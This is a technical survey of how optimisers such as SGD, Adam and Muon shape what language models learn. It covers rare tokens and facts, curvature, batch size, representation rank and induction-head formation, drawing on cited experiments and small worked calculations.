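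### Testing the effect of frequency

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikitext-103 and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. Rare words may be harder to predict for reasons other than their frequency, so the researchers also changed the frequencies directly in tasks without language.

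One experiment added about 10,000 new classes to MNIST, each with five images copied from existing ones and marked with a small barcode in the corner. The ten original digits had about 5,000 images each, so each new class was 1,000 times rarer, but together the new classes made up half of the data. A small convolutional network could fit the original MNIST with either gradient descent or Adam. On the extended version, gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam learned both these and the original digits.

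The same contrast appeared on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SGD and Adam performed similarly on both a ResNet and a vision transformer when all classes were equally common, but a gap appeared on both architectures when class frequencies followed Zipf's law. The gap also appeared in a linear model with random inputs that had no relation to their labels, so neither depth nor attention is necessary for it. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD, as expected if their low frequency was the problem.

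Class imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. If all inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent learns each example separately and at the same speed, whatever its class. Class frequency matters when examples of the same class share directions, because their gradients then add up.

### Weight matrices as associative memories

These arguments apply most directly to the output matrix. A hidden matrix has no separate row for each token, but it can still store associations, such as one from "the capital of Italy" to "Rome". Let $k_i$ be the vector for the prompt of fact $i$ (its key, though not in the sense of an attention key) and $v_i$ the vector for its answer. A linear associative memory is the matrix

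$$W=\sum_i v_ik_i^\top.$$

Each term is an outer product, a rank-one matrix that turns a vector along $k_i$ into one along $v_i$. If the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length one, multiplying $W$ by $k_j$ makes all the other terms zero and returns exactly $v_j$.

Suppose a matrix has to store two facts, one that occurs in 90 per cent of the examples and one that occurs in 10 per cent. For simplicity, let each fact's value equal its key, with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ for the common fact and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ for the rare one. With squared error and weights that start at zero, the first step of gradient descent is along

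$$0.9\,v_1k_1^\top+0.1\,v_2k_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are now the frequencies, so plain SGD strengthens the common association nine times as fast as the rare one. As in the earlier 2-by-2 example, Muon strengthens both directions equally, while Adam without averaging strengthens only the common one at first. The rare association starts to grow only when the common one is about 89 per cent complete and the off-diagonal entries change sign.

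If the keys and values lie along the axes, Adam strengthens both associations equally too. So it can equalise learning across tokens that have their own rows of weights, but may fail to do so across facts that share weights.

### Where Muon helps in a transformer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which matrices benefit from Muon in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model several times, for 10,000 steps each time, using Muon for some of its hidden matrices and Adam for the rest.

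| Hidden matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 3.717 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 |
| Value, output and both feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All | 3.565 |

The query and key matrices have as many weights as the value and output matrices, but using Muon for them gave only a fifth of the improvement. Using Muon everywhere except the queries and keys gave 94 per cent of its full benefit. The pattern also held in a 700-million-parameter model.

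Earlier work on knowledge editing located factual associations in the feed-forward layers, and other work attributed a similar role to the value and output matrices. The results therefore fit the memory account. But the experiment shows only where Muon helps, and these matrices could benefit for reasons unrelated to storing facts.

Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test rare facts directly. They trained a model of the same size to memorise the birthdays, employers and other details of more than 200,000 invented people and answer questions about them. The number of training examples per person followed a power law. The model soon answered almost perfectly about the most common people, whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or SGD with momentum. On the rarest people, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned fastest and most evenly.

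Muon again helped with the rare people when it trained only the value, output and feed-forward matrices, but helped little when it trained only the query and key matrices. Its average advantage over Adam shrank when the researchers made the frequencies more even. These two results are the strongest evidence for the account because they link Muon's benefit to particular matrices and to rarity. Muon did no better than Adam on rare cases of in-context linear regression, a comparison task that relied mainly on queries and keys.

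### A proof for one layer

Wang and colleagues also prove that the optimisers differ when they train a one-layer memory. The memory stores $K$ facts with perpendicular keys and perpendicular values, and a softmax turns its output into probabilities. Common facts all have one frequency, and rare facts all have another. The weights start at zero, and each optimiser takes one step, just large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of $1-\epsilon$. The theorem bounds the probability of the worst-learned fact after that step.

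For gradient descent, this probability is of order $\epsilon^{-r}K^{r-1}$, where $r$ is the frequency of a rare fact divided by that of a common one. Suppose a fifth of 10,000 facts make up 80 per cent of the data, so each common fact is 16 times as frequent as each rare one. When gradient descent has raised the probability of the correct answer to 99 per cent for common facts, it is only 0.024 per cent for rare ones, barely above the 0.01 per cent of a random guess.

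Under Muon, the worst-learned fact has almost the same probability as the best, whatever the orientation of the vectors, and this also holds over many steps. Under Adam, simplified to sign descent, the outcome depends on the orientation. For some sets of vectors, Adam is as balanced as Muon. For others, the probability of the worst fact is at most of order $\epsilon^{-0.7}K^{-0.3}$, which falls slowly as the number of facts $K$ grows. With 10,000 facts and $\epsilon=0.01$, this expression is larger than 1, so the theorem does not guarantee any imbalance at that size. In the simulations, however, sign descent was about as unbalanced as gradient descent when the vectors shared coordinates.

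The assumption that the vectors are perpendicular is hard to meet because it requires at least as many dimensions as facts. Wang and colleagues measured the vectors for 3,000 facts in Llama 3 and found average angles near 90 degrees. However, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. Small overlaps can still add up when a matrix stores many more facts than it has dimensions, a case the proof does not cover.

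### Gradient noise and uneven curvature

Rare tokens are one of several proposed reasons for Adam's advantage over SGD. An earlier hypothesis was that the minibatch gradients of language models contain occasional very large errors, which harm SGD more than Adam. If so, the gap should shrink as batches get larger and the errors average out. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* by increasing the batch until it contained the whole dataset. The gap persisted or grew on three language tasks. In full-batch training, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap.

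A full batch has no sampling noise but the same token frequencies, so this experiment distinguishes the effect of noise from that of rare tokens. Uneven curvature also remains in a full batch, so its effect cannot be separated from that of rare tokens here.

In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that the cause is uneven curvature. They split the Hessian into one block for each group of weights, such as the queries of one layer or the embedding, and compared the blocks' eigenvalues, which measure curvature in different directions. The eigenvalues were similar across blocks in convolutional networks but very different in transformers. By their measure, the average difference between blocks was about 0.1 in each of two convolutional networks and 83 in GPT-2.

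SGD uses the same learning rate for all blocks of parameters. Suppose one block has curvatures of 1 and 2 and another has curvatures of 100 and 200. The second block's higher curvatures limit the learning rate, so the first block learns slowly. On such problems, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest across all blocks, here 200. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) gives a bound on Adam's number of steps that depends only on the largest such ratio within a single block, here 2.

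Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the layers of a small feed-forward network to make curvature more uneven across blocks. SGD fell further behind Adam as the unevenness grew, even though the task was MNIST, whose classes are about equally common. Uneven curvature can therefore create a gap between SGD and Adam without rare classes.

Conversely, rare classes can create a gap without differences between blocks. The linear model in the 2024 experiments by Kunstner and colleagues has only one weight matrix, and so no separate blocks, but rare classes still make the curvature uneven within that matrix. Once the model predicts the right class with probability $p$, the curvature for that class's row is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)\pi_k$. The gradient for the row is proportional to $(1-p)\pi_k$, so dividing by its size partly corrects for the curvature. The two explanations therefore overlap,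 since class frequency and architecture are both sources of uneven curvature.

Results on DNA support a separate role for the architecture. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) trained a GPT model on the human genome with a vocabulary of five tokens that were almost equally common. Adam still beat SGD, as it did with a transformer that predicted a numerical property of molecules, a task with no classes. The gap therefore doesn't require rare output tokens. Results for vision transformers conflict. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap on ordinary ImageNet, whereas the 2024 experiments found hardly any unless the classes were imbalanced.

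### Small batches

SGD can still train language models. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tuned SGD, Adam, Muon and another optimiser on a model with 30 million active parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. All four reached a similar loss at the smallest batch sizes, and the gap between them widened as the batch grew.

They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with plain SGD, one sequence per step and no momentum. It matched a model trained with AdamW at a batch size of 512, although the AdamW run used standard, untuned settings. When they tuned the learning rates for a 124-million-parameter model, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW.

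In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) also examined token frequency. They trained 160-million-parameter models on 1.3 billion tokens. SGD with momentum nearly matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but did far worse at 1,024. At 1,024, SGD trailed Adam on all tokens, and most on rare ones. At 64, the extra difficulty with rare tokens disappeared, although the token frequencies were the same. They concluded that class imbalance alone does not produce a gap between SGD and Adam in every training regime.

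The frequency account can explain this result because, for a fixed amount of text, a batch size of 64 allows 16 times as many steps as a batch size of 1,024. In the parabola example, the rare token has 37 per cent of its error left after 1,000 steps of gradient descent and almost none after 16,000. Learning the rare token is still 1,000 times slower than learning the common one, but training now lasts long enough for both. This explanation assumes that the extra noise of small batches does not force a much lower learning rate. It is consistent with the experiments, where SGD also caught up at larger batch sizes when it had more steps.

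Adam gains more from large batches than SGD does because averaging makes the sign of the gradient more reliable. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the true slope for a weight is a hundredth of the typical noise from one example. With one example per step, the sign is right 50.4 per cent of the time, so sign descent advances by 0.8 per cent of a step on average. With 1,024 examples, the sign is right 63 per cent of the time and the average advance is 25 per cent of a step. SGD's average step is the same in both cases. Srećković and colleagues confirmed that direction matters more than length. At a batch size of 1,024, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length worked about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length behaved like SGD.

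In some of the longest runs, including one with a billion-parameter model, small-batch SGD beat Adam. That result may overstate SGD's strength, because the runs kept Adam's $\beta_2$ at 0.95. Marek and colleagues found that small batches need a much higher value, about 0.9999 at a batch size of one, so that Adam still averages over a similar amount of text.

Small batches are rarely an option for the largest models. Marek and colleagues note that training efficiently on a large cluster can require batches of many millions of tokens, where the choice of optimiser matters most.

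### Learning rare facts sooner or storing them differently

Most of these results concern learning speed, and an optimiser can learn rare facts sooner without storing them differently. In the two-fact example, the keys span the whole space, so only one matrix has zero squared error. SGD, Adam and Muon all approach that matrix and differ only in when they learn each association. If training stops early, SGD's matrix has a weaker rare association, but this would disappear with more steps.

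In Wang and colleagues' language models, Muon gave the value, output and feed-forward matrices more even singular values than Adam did, from the start of training and across ten random seeds. They interpret this as evidence that the matrices store common and rare knowledge with similar strength. However, they compared the models after equal numbers of steps, when the Muon model had a lower loss and had probably learned more rare associations. Muon also made the singular values of the query and key matrices more even, although this barely improved the loss. More even singular values therefore don't by themselves show that a matrix has stored more rare facts, since Muon strengthens every direction in the gradient, including any that come from noise.

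Showing that two models store facts in different forms requires comparing models that know the same facts equally well. The routing task of Dragutinović and colleagues meets that condition on a small scale, since both networks fitted all the training combinations but only the one trained with SGD used a shared code. The biography experiment would meet it if the researchers compared the models' weights at equal accuracy on the rare people, or tested whether both models could use a rare fact to answer a new kind of question.

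## Language-model experiments: similar loss, different representations

When two models have the same loss, differences in their activations can't be explained only by one model having learned more. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared such models using artificial text. It found that models can predict text equally well and still differ in how useful their activations are.

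### Equal loss, unequal usefulness

Liu and colleagues generated text from a random grammar, from a simpler random process, and from Meta's OPT language models. Because they knew each source's true probabilities, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196 for the grammar. They trained models to fill in masked tokens. They tested how useful a model's activations were by training a linear classifier on them to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure, such as the symbol at a certain place in its parse tree.

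| Model of the grammar text | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer with an adversarial objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two transformers had the same 235-million-parameter architecture and were both trained with AdamW. The adversarial objective was an extra training goal designed to make the activations less useful for later tasks without raising the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose activations are the correct probabilities. It has the lowest loss and the least useful activations of the three models.

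Changes that were less artificial had similar effects. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and larger models had more useful activations than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

These differences corresponded to differences in flatness, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, where a lower trace means a flatter loss. On a third task, the ordinary transformer reached 55.7 per cent and had a trace of 8.0, while the adversarial one reached 50.2 per cent and had a trace of 19.3. The trace also fell as training continued and as models grew.

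Liu and colleagues give a reason why plain SGD might favour flat solutions in language modelling. Suppose a word should fill a gap with probability 0.9, and the model has learned this. Let $g$ be the slope of the word's log odds with respect to some weight. The gradient of the loss is $-0.1g$ when the word appears and $0.9g$ when it doesn't. This averages to zero, but the mean square is

$$0.9\,(0.1g)^2+0.1\,(0.9g)^2=0.09\,g^2.$$

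The curvature of the average loss along this weight is also $0.9\times0.1\times g^2$. Gradient noise and curvature are equal in every direction if the model's probabilities are exactly right. With one example per minibatch, the entropic loss at the best solutions is then $L+\frac\eta4\operatorname{tr}H$, so SGD drifts towards the flattest of them. The copying network with unequal noise behaved differently because squared error implicitly assumes equal noise in all directions.

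The proof covers neither the experiments, which used AdamW, nor ordinary pre-training, which ends before the model reaches the lowest possible loss. Flatness might also be a by-product of whatever made the activations useful.

Liu and colleagues proved a connection between flatness and transfer in one small example. A one-layer transformer is given a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one of them masked, and has to restore the masked bracket. It can do this with two neurons that count the surplus of one kind of bracket over the other, or with many random neurons whose contributions partly cancel. Both solutions are perfect, but the one with random neurons is sharper. The counting neurons also work on strings with unequal numbers of brackets, once the output weights are refitted on a few such strings. The theorem states that the flattest solution transfers in this way.

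### How rank grows with width

These experiments show that training can influence a model's representations without changing its loss, but none of them compared two optimisers. Jha and Reagen (2026) made that comparison in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, using GPT-style models of about 160 and 350 million parameters. They asked how much of a feed-forward layer's width its activations use. The width, $D$, is the number of hidden coordinates in the layer, and it took eight values from 768 to 6,144 in the smaller model and four from 1,024 to 4,096 in the larger one. Each of the smaller models trained on 3.15 billion tokens and each of the larger ones on 4.19 billion.

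Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the hidden activations along their $i$-th principal direction, and $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ its share of the total. Jha and Reagen use two versions of effective rank:

$$R_{\text{soft}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad R_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The soft and hard ranks both equal $n$ if the activations spread evenly over $n$ directions, but many weak directions raise the soft rank much more than the hard rank. Suppose one direction has half of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. The soft rank is then 20 and the hard rank is 3.96. If 200 directions share that second half instead, the soft rank rises to 28, while the hard rank only reaches 3.98. The hard rank therefore grows substantially only when the strongest directions have a smaller share of the variance.

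For each optimiser, Jha and Reagen fitted a power law, $R\propto D^\beta$, between the rank $R$ and the width $D$. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the width doubles the rank, and if $\beta$ is 0, the rank doesn't change. They fitted the law separately for three groups of tokens that each make up about a third of the text: the 30 most common tokens, the next 1,215, and the remaining 49,059.

The experiments covered AdamW, Muon and two relatives of Muon. NorMuon also normalises each neuron's update. Dion orthogonalises the update within a limited number of directions, here between a half and a sixteenth of the full number. The table gives the exponents for the smaller model.

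| Optimiser | Hard rank, common tokens | Hard rank, middle | Hard rank, rare | Soft rank, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| NorMuon | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Dion (1/2) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Dion (1/16) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

For rare tokens, doubling the width raises the hard rank by about 36 per cent under AdamW and doubles it under Muon. AdamW's exponent of 0.44 has an uncertainty of 0.31, and there was only one run for each optimiser and width. The contrast persisted in the larger model, where the exponents were 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon. Across three learning rates for each optimiser in the smaller model, Muon's exponent for rare tokens was never below 0.80, and AdamW's was never above 0.44.

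The Dion runs provide the best evidence about the cause. As the update's rank fell from a half to a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of full rank, the exponent for rare tokens fell from 0.88 to 0.67, 0.48 and 0.40. Orthogonalisation therefore seems to help the hard rank grow only if it acts on enough directions. This fits the earlier comparison of single steps, in which Muon strengthened directions that Adam left out.

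However, the AdamW runs may be a weak baseline. Jha and Reagen trained all models without the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start. Under Muon, perplexity fell steadily from 31.8 to 26.2 as the layers got wider. Under AdamW, it fell from 38.2 to 31.7 at six times the stream's width, then rose to 32.4 at eight times. The widest AdamW models may have trained poorly, which could also have lowered the fitted exponents. The Muon, NorMuon and Dion runs also differed from the AdamW runs in using Lion, an optimiser based on the sign of the averaged gradient, for the embeddings and output head.

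The architecture matters too. Replacing 12 attention heads with 6 wider ones, without changing the number of parameters, raised AdamW's exponent for rare tokens from 0.44 to 0.75 and Muon's from 1.02 to 1.39. Jha and Reagen report that the optimiser had a larger effect than this change in 28 of 30 comparisons. But their method favours the optimiser, because it compares the largest gain that any alternative achieved over AdamW with the effect of a single change to the architecture.

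### Which runs had the same loss

After the same amount of training, AdamW's perplexity was much higher than Muon's at every width, so those runs can't be used to compare representations at equal loss. Jha and Reagen therefore trained the AdamW models for twice as long, which brought their perplexity close to that of Dion (1/16), but not to Muon's.

| Run | Steps | Perplexity, narrowest to widest | Hard-rank exponent, all tokens | Hard-rank exponent, rare tokens |
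|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,000 | 38.2 to 32.4 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| AdamW | 12,000 | 34.3 to 28.3 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Dion (1/16) | 6,000 | 34.2 to 29.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Muon | 6,000 | 31.8 to 26.2 | 0.82 | 1.02 |

The perplexities match only approximately. They were almost the same for the narrowest models, but at some larger widths AdamW's was nearly one point lower. At those widths, AdamW's perplexity was between those of Dion (1/16) and Dion (1/8).

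At similar loss, the hard rank grew with width under Dion but hardly at all under AdamW, so more training would not have brought AdamW's hard rank up to Dion's. But the AdamW models were also trained on twice as much text, so the optimiser was not the only difference. After 6,000 steps, the exponents for rare tokens were almost the same under both optimisers. They differed at matched loss because AdamW's fell during the second half of its run, and Dion's might also have fallen with a longer run.

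Muon and NorMuon are more closely matched in loss, though Jha and Reagen don't present them as a matched pair. At every width, their perplexities differed by no more than about 0.2 after the same amount of text. In the smaller model, their exponents for middle and rare tokens were also almost the same. But when the researchers removed rotary position embeddings, the usual means of giving attention information about word order, from the larger model, the hard-rank exponent for the 30 most common tokens was 1.29 under Muon and 0.66 under NorMuon. Perplexity still differed by at most 0.15. Each exponent comes from only four runs, but the comparison suggests that changing the update rule can alter a model's geometry even when the training text is the same and the loss is nearly the same.

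### Typing errors and new tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested whether a difference in geometry affects what a model can do, using language models of 124 and 354 million parameters trained with Adam or Muon. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and trained the models on the same text, which matched the training budget but not the loss. They did not include SGD in these experiments, so the results don't show how a model trained with it would compare.

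In the first test, the models predicted text with typing errors. The researchers added, dropped, swapped or mistyped letters at five levels of severity. In the smaller model, average perplexity was 39.7 with Adam and 37.9 with Muon. In the larger one, it was 33.6 with Adam and 31.9 with Muon. Muon also had the lower perplexity for each type of error.

These numbers alone don't show that Muon's features are more robust, since a model that predicts clean text better will usually predict misspelled text better too. At both sizes, the Muon-trained model's loss on misspelled text is about 0.05 lower. If its loss on clean text was also 0.05 lower, the errors raised both models' losses equally. A test of robustness would compare how much the errors raise each model's loss, preferably for two models with the same loss on clean text.

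In the second test, Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three collections of instructions and answers, using Adam for all of them.

| Perplexity after fine-tuning | Adam, 124 million | Muon, 124 million | Adam, 354 million | Muon, 354 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 16.25 | 15.12 | 12.53 | 12.23 |
| Dolly | 8.99 | 8.61 | 7.85 | 7.62 |
| WizardLM | 51.91 | 45.75 | 27.28 | 26.68 |

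The Muon-trained model did better in all six comparisons. The results for the smaller models are averages over three runs that varied a good deal. On WizardLM, for example, the standard deviations were 6.9 for Adam and 5.6 for Muon. The larger models had one run each, and Adam and Muon differed by only 2 to 3 per cent. Here too, Muon's advantage could come from a lower loss at the start of fine-tuning.

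Ruan and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the model's final token scores. They then measured the margin, the score of the correct token minus the highest score of any other. Margins were larger with Muon in most layers of the smaller model. In the larger one, the average margin was −3.07 with Adam and −3.04 with Muon. Negative margins are normal, because several next tokens are often plausible. This difference is tiny, and a model with a lower loss would tend to have larger margins anyway.

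In the smaller model, the average effective rank of the activations was 16.0 with Muon, 44 per cent higher than the 11.1 with Adam. In the larger model, it was 29.7 with Muon, only 5 per cent higher than the 28.3 with Adam. It is hard to know whether the effect weakens with scale, because the larger model had only one run per optimiser.

### Fine-tuning with the same optimiser

Fine-tuning all the models with Adam may have put the Muon-trained ones at a disadvantage. Liu, Wang and Zhang, in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), recommend fine-tuning all of a model's weights with the optimiser that pre-trained it, or one from the same family. They report that this gives the best balance between learning the new task and retaining what the model already knew. Their experiments used mainly small models, and their supporting theory relies on approximations.

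If this result holds for larger models, the choice of optimiser affects the weights in a way that still matters after pre-training. One possible reason is that networks with the same output can respond differently to the next training step, as in the earlier example with two weights. Weights trained with Muon might likewise suit Muon's steps better than Adam's. This could happen even if the two models had the same features and circuits, as long as their weights differed.

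Ruan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments measured performance on the new data rather than forgetting, so their results don't contradict the recommendation. Less forgetting is also not always an advantage. The extra memorisation that Liu, Wang and Zhang found with Muon could be useful for facts but undesirable for private data.

### Muon and shared structure

The better transfer to new tasks seems to conflict with the toy experiments, in which networks trained with Muon or Spectral GD failed to share structure across input domains or number skips. A theorem by Ruan and colleagues suggests how the same tendency could produce both results. Unlike their language experiments, the theorem compares the optimisers at exactly equal loss.

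In their model, classes form groups, as breeds of dog do. Each input has a component of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a component of strength $b$ that belongs to its class alone, where $b$ is at least as large as $a$. A linear classifier starts from zero and learns to name the class. Its scores separate the groups with some strength $v$ and the classes within a group with strength $u$. For groups of $n$ classes, simplified versions of Muon and Adam without momentum keep the ratio of these strengths constant throughout training:

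$$\Big(\frac vu\Big)_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \Big(\frac vu\Big)_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With ten groups of ten classes and $a=b$, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. Gradient descent's ratio starts at 11 and stays above Muon's at least until the loss has fallen from 4.6 to about 0.0001. A lower ratio gives a larger average margin at equal loss. It also gives a higher effective rank, here 54 for Muon and 14 for Adam, out of a possible 99.

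Muon comes out ahead because it puts less weight on what classes have in common, which helps when the task is to tell similar classes apart. On the routing task, plain SGD's preference for shared directions was an advantage. Muon's levelling of strong and weak directions could therefore help on one task and harm on another.

This explanation is speculative for language models. The theorem covers one layer, equally frequent classes and noiseless training. The result for Adam also assumes that the components lie along the coordinate axes, though the result for Muon does not. The toy experiments also used far smaller networks and tested combinations deliberately left out of the training data, while Ruan and colleagues used misspelled versions of familiar text and further training on new text.

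The toy and language results do not refute each other, mainly because their baselines differ. SGD was the better optimiser in the toy tasks, whereas the language experiments compared Muon only with Adam. A Muon-trained language model could therefore have better features than an Adam-trained one and still share less structure than an SGD-trained one would, if SGD could reach the same loss.

### Why a higher rank is not a better representation

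Several of these findings rely on rank as evidence of richer features, but the same experiments contain counterexamples. In Jha and Reagen's widest AdamW models, the hard rank for rare tokens fell from 394 after 4,000 steps to 246 after 12,000, while perplexity kept improving. Their measurements on the 350-million-parameter model, with feed-forward layers four times as wide as the residual stream, also depend on where in the layer they were taken.

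| Optimiser | Hard rank before the nonlinearity | Hard rank after it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 28 | 547 | 28.4 |
| Dion (1/16) | 85 | 799 | 24.9 |
| Dion (1/2) | 148 | 989 | 23.3 |
| Muon | 165 | 864 | 23.0 |
| NorMuon | 177 | 811 | 22.8 |

When rank is measured before the nonlinearity, optimisers with higher rank have lower perplexity. When it is measured after, Dion (1/2) has the highest rank but not the lowest perplexity, and NorMuon has the lowest perplexity but a lower rank than Muon. The order of optimisers by "richness" would therefore depend on where one measured rank.

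A vision transformer that Ruan and colleagues trained gives another counterexample. Its average effective rank was higher with SGD than with Adam (3.4 against 1.9), but its accuracy on corrupted images was lower (49 per cent against 54). Muon gave the highest figures for both, at 6.9 and 56 per cent.

A single strong direction can also lower the effective rank without removing any other feature. Suppose activations have 100 equally strong, perpendicular directions, for an effective rank of 100. If one of them becomes 30 times as strong, the effective rank by Ruan and colleagues' formula drops to 2.2, but a later layer could still read all 100 directions. Outlier dimensions like those in Adam-trained models could therefore explain part of a low rank, although models that combine Muon with Adam for the embeddings can have large outliers too.

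Conversely, additional directions need not be useful, since they might carry noise or information that has little to do with a token's meaning. Jha and Reagen measured how much of the variation in the activations for rare tokens depends on the token's position in the text. In one layer of a NorMuon-trained model, the nonlinearity raised this share by 71 percentage points, whereas in the AdamW-trained model it never raised it by more than one point. Some of the additional directions might therefore encode a token's position. That could be useful, but it can't be determined from the rank alone.

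Rank is even less informative about circuits. Rotating the activations doesn't change their rank, and neither does changing which later component reads them. Two models could have equal ranks even if only one forms an induction head. They could also implement the same circuit with different ranks, as in the earlier example of two successive linear layers.

To show that two optimisers produce different circuits, researchers would have to find the components responsible for a particular behaviour in each model. They could then switch these off, or replace their activations with those from another input, and compare the effects. Jha and Reagen compare overall geometry and state that their measures do not fully characterise task performance. Ruan and colleagues' probes come closer to testing function, but they measure what a linear classifier can extract from a layer, which may differ from what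 the model uses.

### Comparing released models

Released models are far larger than the ones in the experiments, but the optimizer's effect is hard to isolate by comparing them because they also differ in other ways. DeepSeek, for instance, used AdamW for DeepSeek-V3 and mostly Muon for DeepSeek-V4, but the two models also differ in size and training text, and either difference could change the effective rank or the circuits. More varied text could by itself lead a model to spread its activations over more directions. Developers also fine-tune their models in different ways before release.

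Comparing models from many developers would not isolate the optimiser's effect if the choice of optimiser is correlated with other choices. Muon is overrepresented among the most capable models with a disclosed optimiser, but this may be because developers with better data and more computing power adopted it sooner. Attributing a difference to Muon would require training the same architecture on the same text with a well-tuned AdamW and comparing the two models at the same loss.

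## Observing training runs: when circuits appear

Examining a circuit in a finished model reveals little about how it formed, so researchers save the model's weights at intervals during training and study these checkpoints in order. Some also intervene during training, for example by suppressing a component to see what fails to develop without it.

### The jump when induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers throughout training. They identified induction heads by testing which heads matched and copied tokens in repeated sequences of random tokens, where phrases memorised from the training text do not help.

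They also measured how much each model gains from a long context, by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and roughly 0.4 after 5 billion. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gain then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models was perhaps the first 1 to 2 per cent of training.

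The loss curve has a visible bump at this point. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the bump on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Two of the changes were ones that an induction head would cause. The later model was better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

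Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers also changed the architecture. To remove the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer, they let each head $h$ mix the previous position's key into the current one,

$$k_j^h\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where $\alpha^h$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. One-layer models, which otherwise never gained much from a long context, now did, and deeper models reached the jump sooner. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads after training destroyed almost all of the gain.

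The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for them and did not remove any heads. They also point out that a more general change, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the better use of context.

The jump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and it occurred in the same way in some small models trained on different text. It therefore seems to arise from the training process itself. Saddle-to-saddle theory also predicts a plateau followed by a sudden drop, but testing that explanation requires looking inside the circuit.

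### What an induction head has to learn

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the jump in a transformer small enough to train on a laptop. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The model had to give the matching label. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model could not memorise them.

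During a long plateau, the model split its probability between the two labels in the sequence and was right about half the time. Its accuracy then rose to almost 100 per cent as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into three parts.

| Part | What it has to learn |
|---|---|
| Previous token | A head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its content forward |
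| Matching | A head in the second layer reads its query and key from the right directions of the residual stream and matches them |
| Copying | The same head reads its value from the right directions and turns it into a prediction |

To find out which parts cause the delay, they used a method they call clamping. They set one part's output to its correct value from the first step onwards, so the rest of the network learned as if that part were already finished.

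With no part of the network held fixed, the jump lasted about 200,000 iterations. Fixing only the attention pattern of a first-layer head made little difference, but fixing everything the first layer contributes shortened the jump to about 75,000 iterations. When the network had only copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start, with no plateau. The curve was also much smoother when only matching was left. The jump therefore comes from the way the parts depend on one another, not from any single part that has to be learned suddenly.

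A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the three parts, and let the loss be $\frac12(1-abc)^2$. The slope for $a$ is proportional to $bc$, so $a$ hardly moves while $b$ and $c$ are small, and the same holds for the other two. The table gives the time the product $abc$ takes to reach half its target of 1 when each unclamped number starts at 0.01.

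| Clamped to the correct value | Gradient flow | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.78 |
| $c$ | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.68 | 0.49 |

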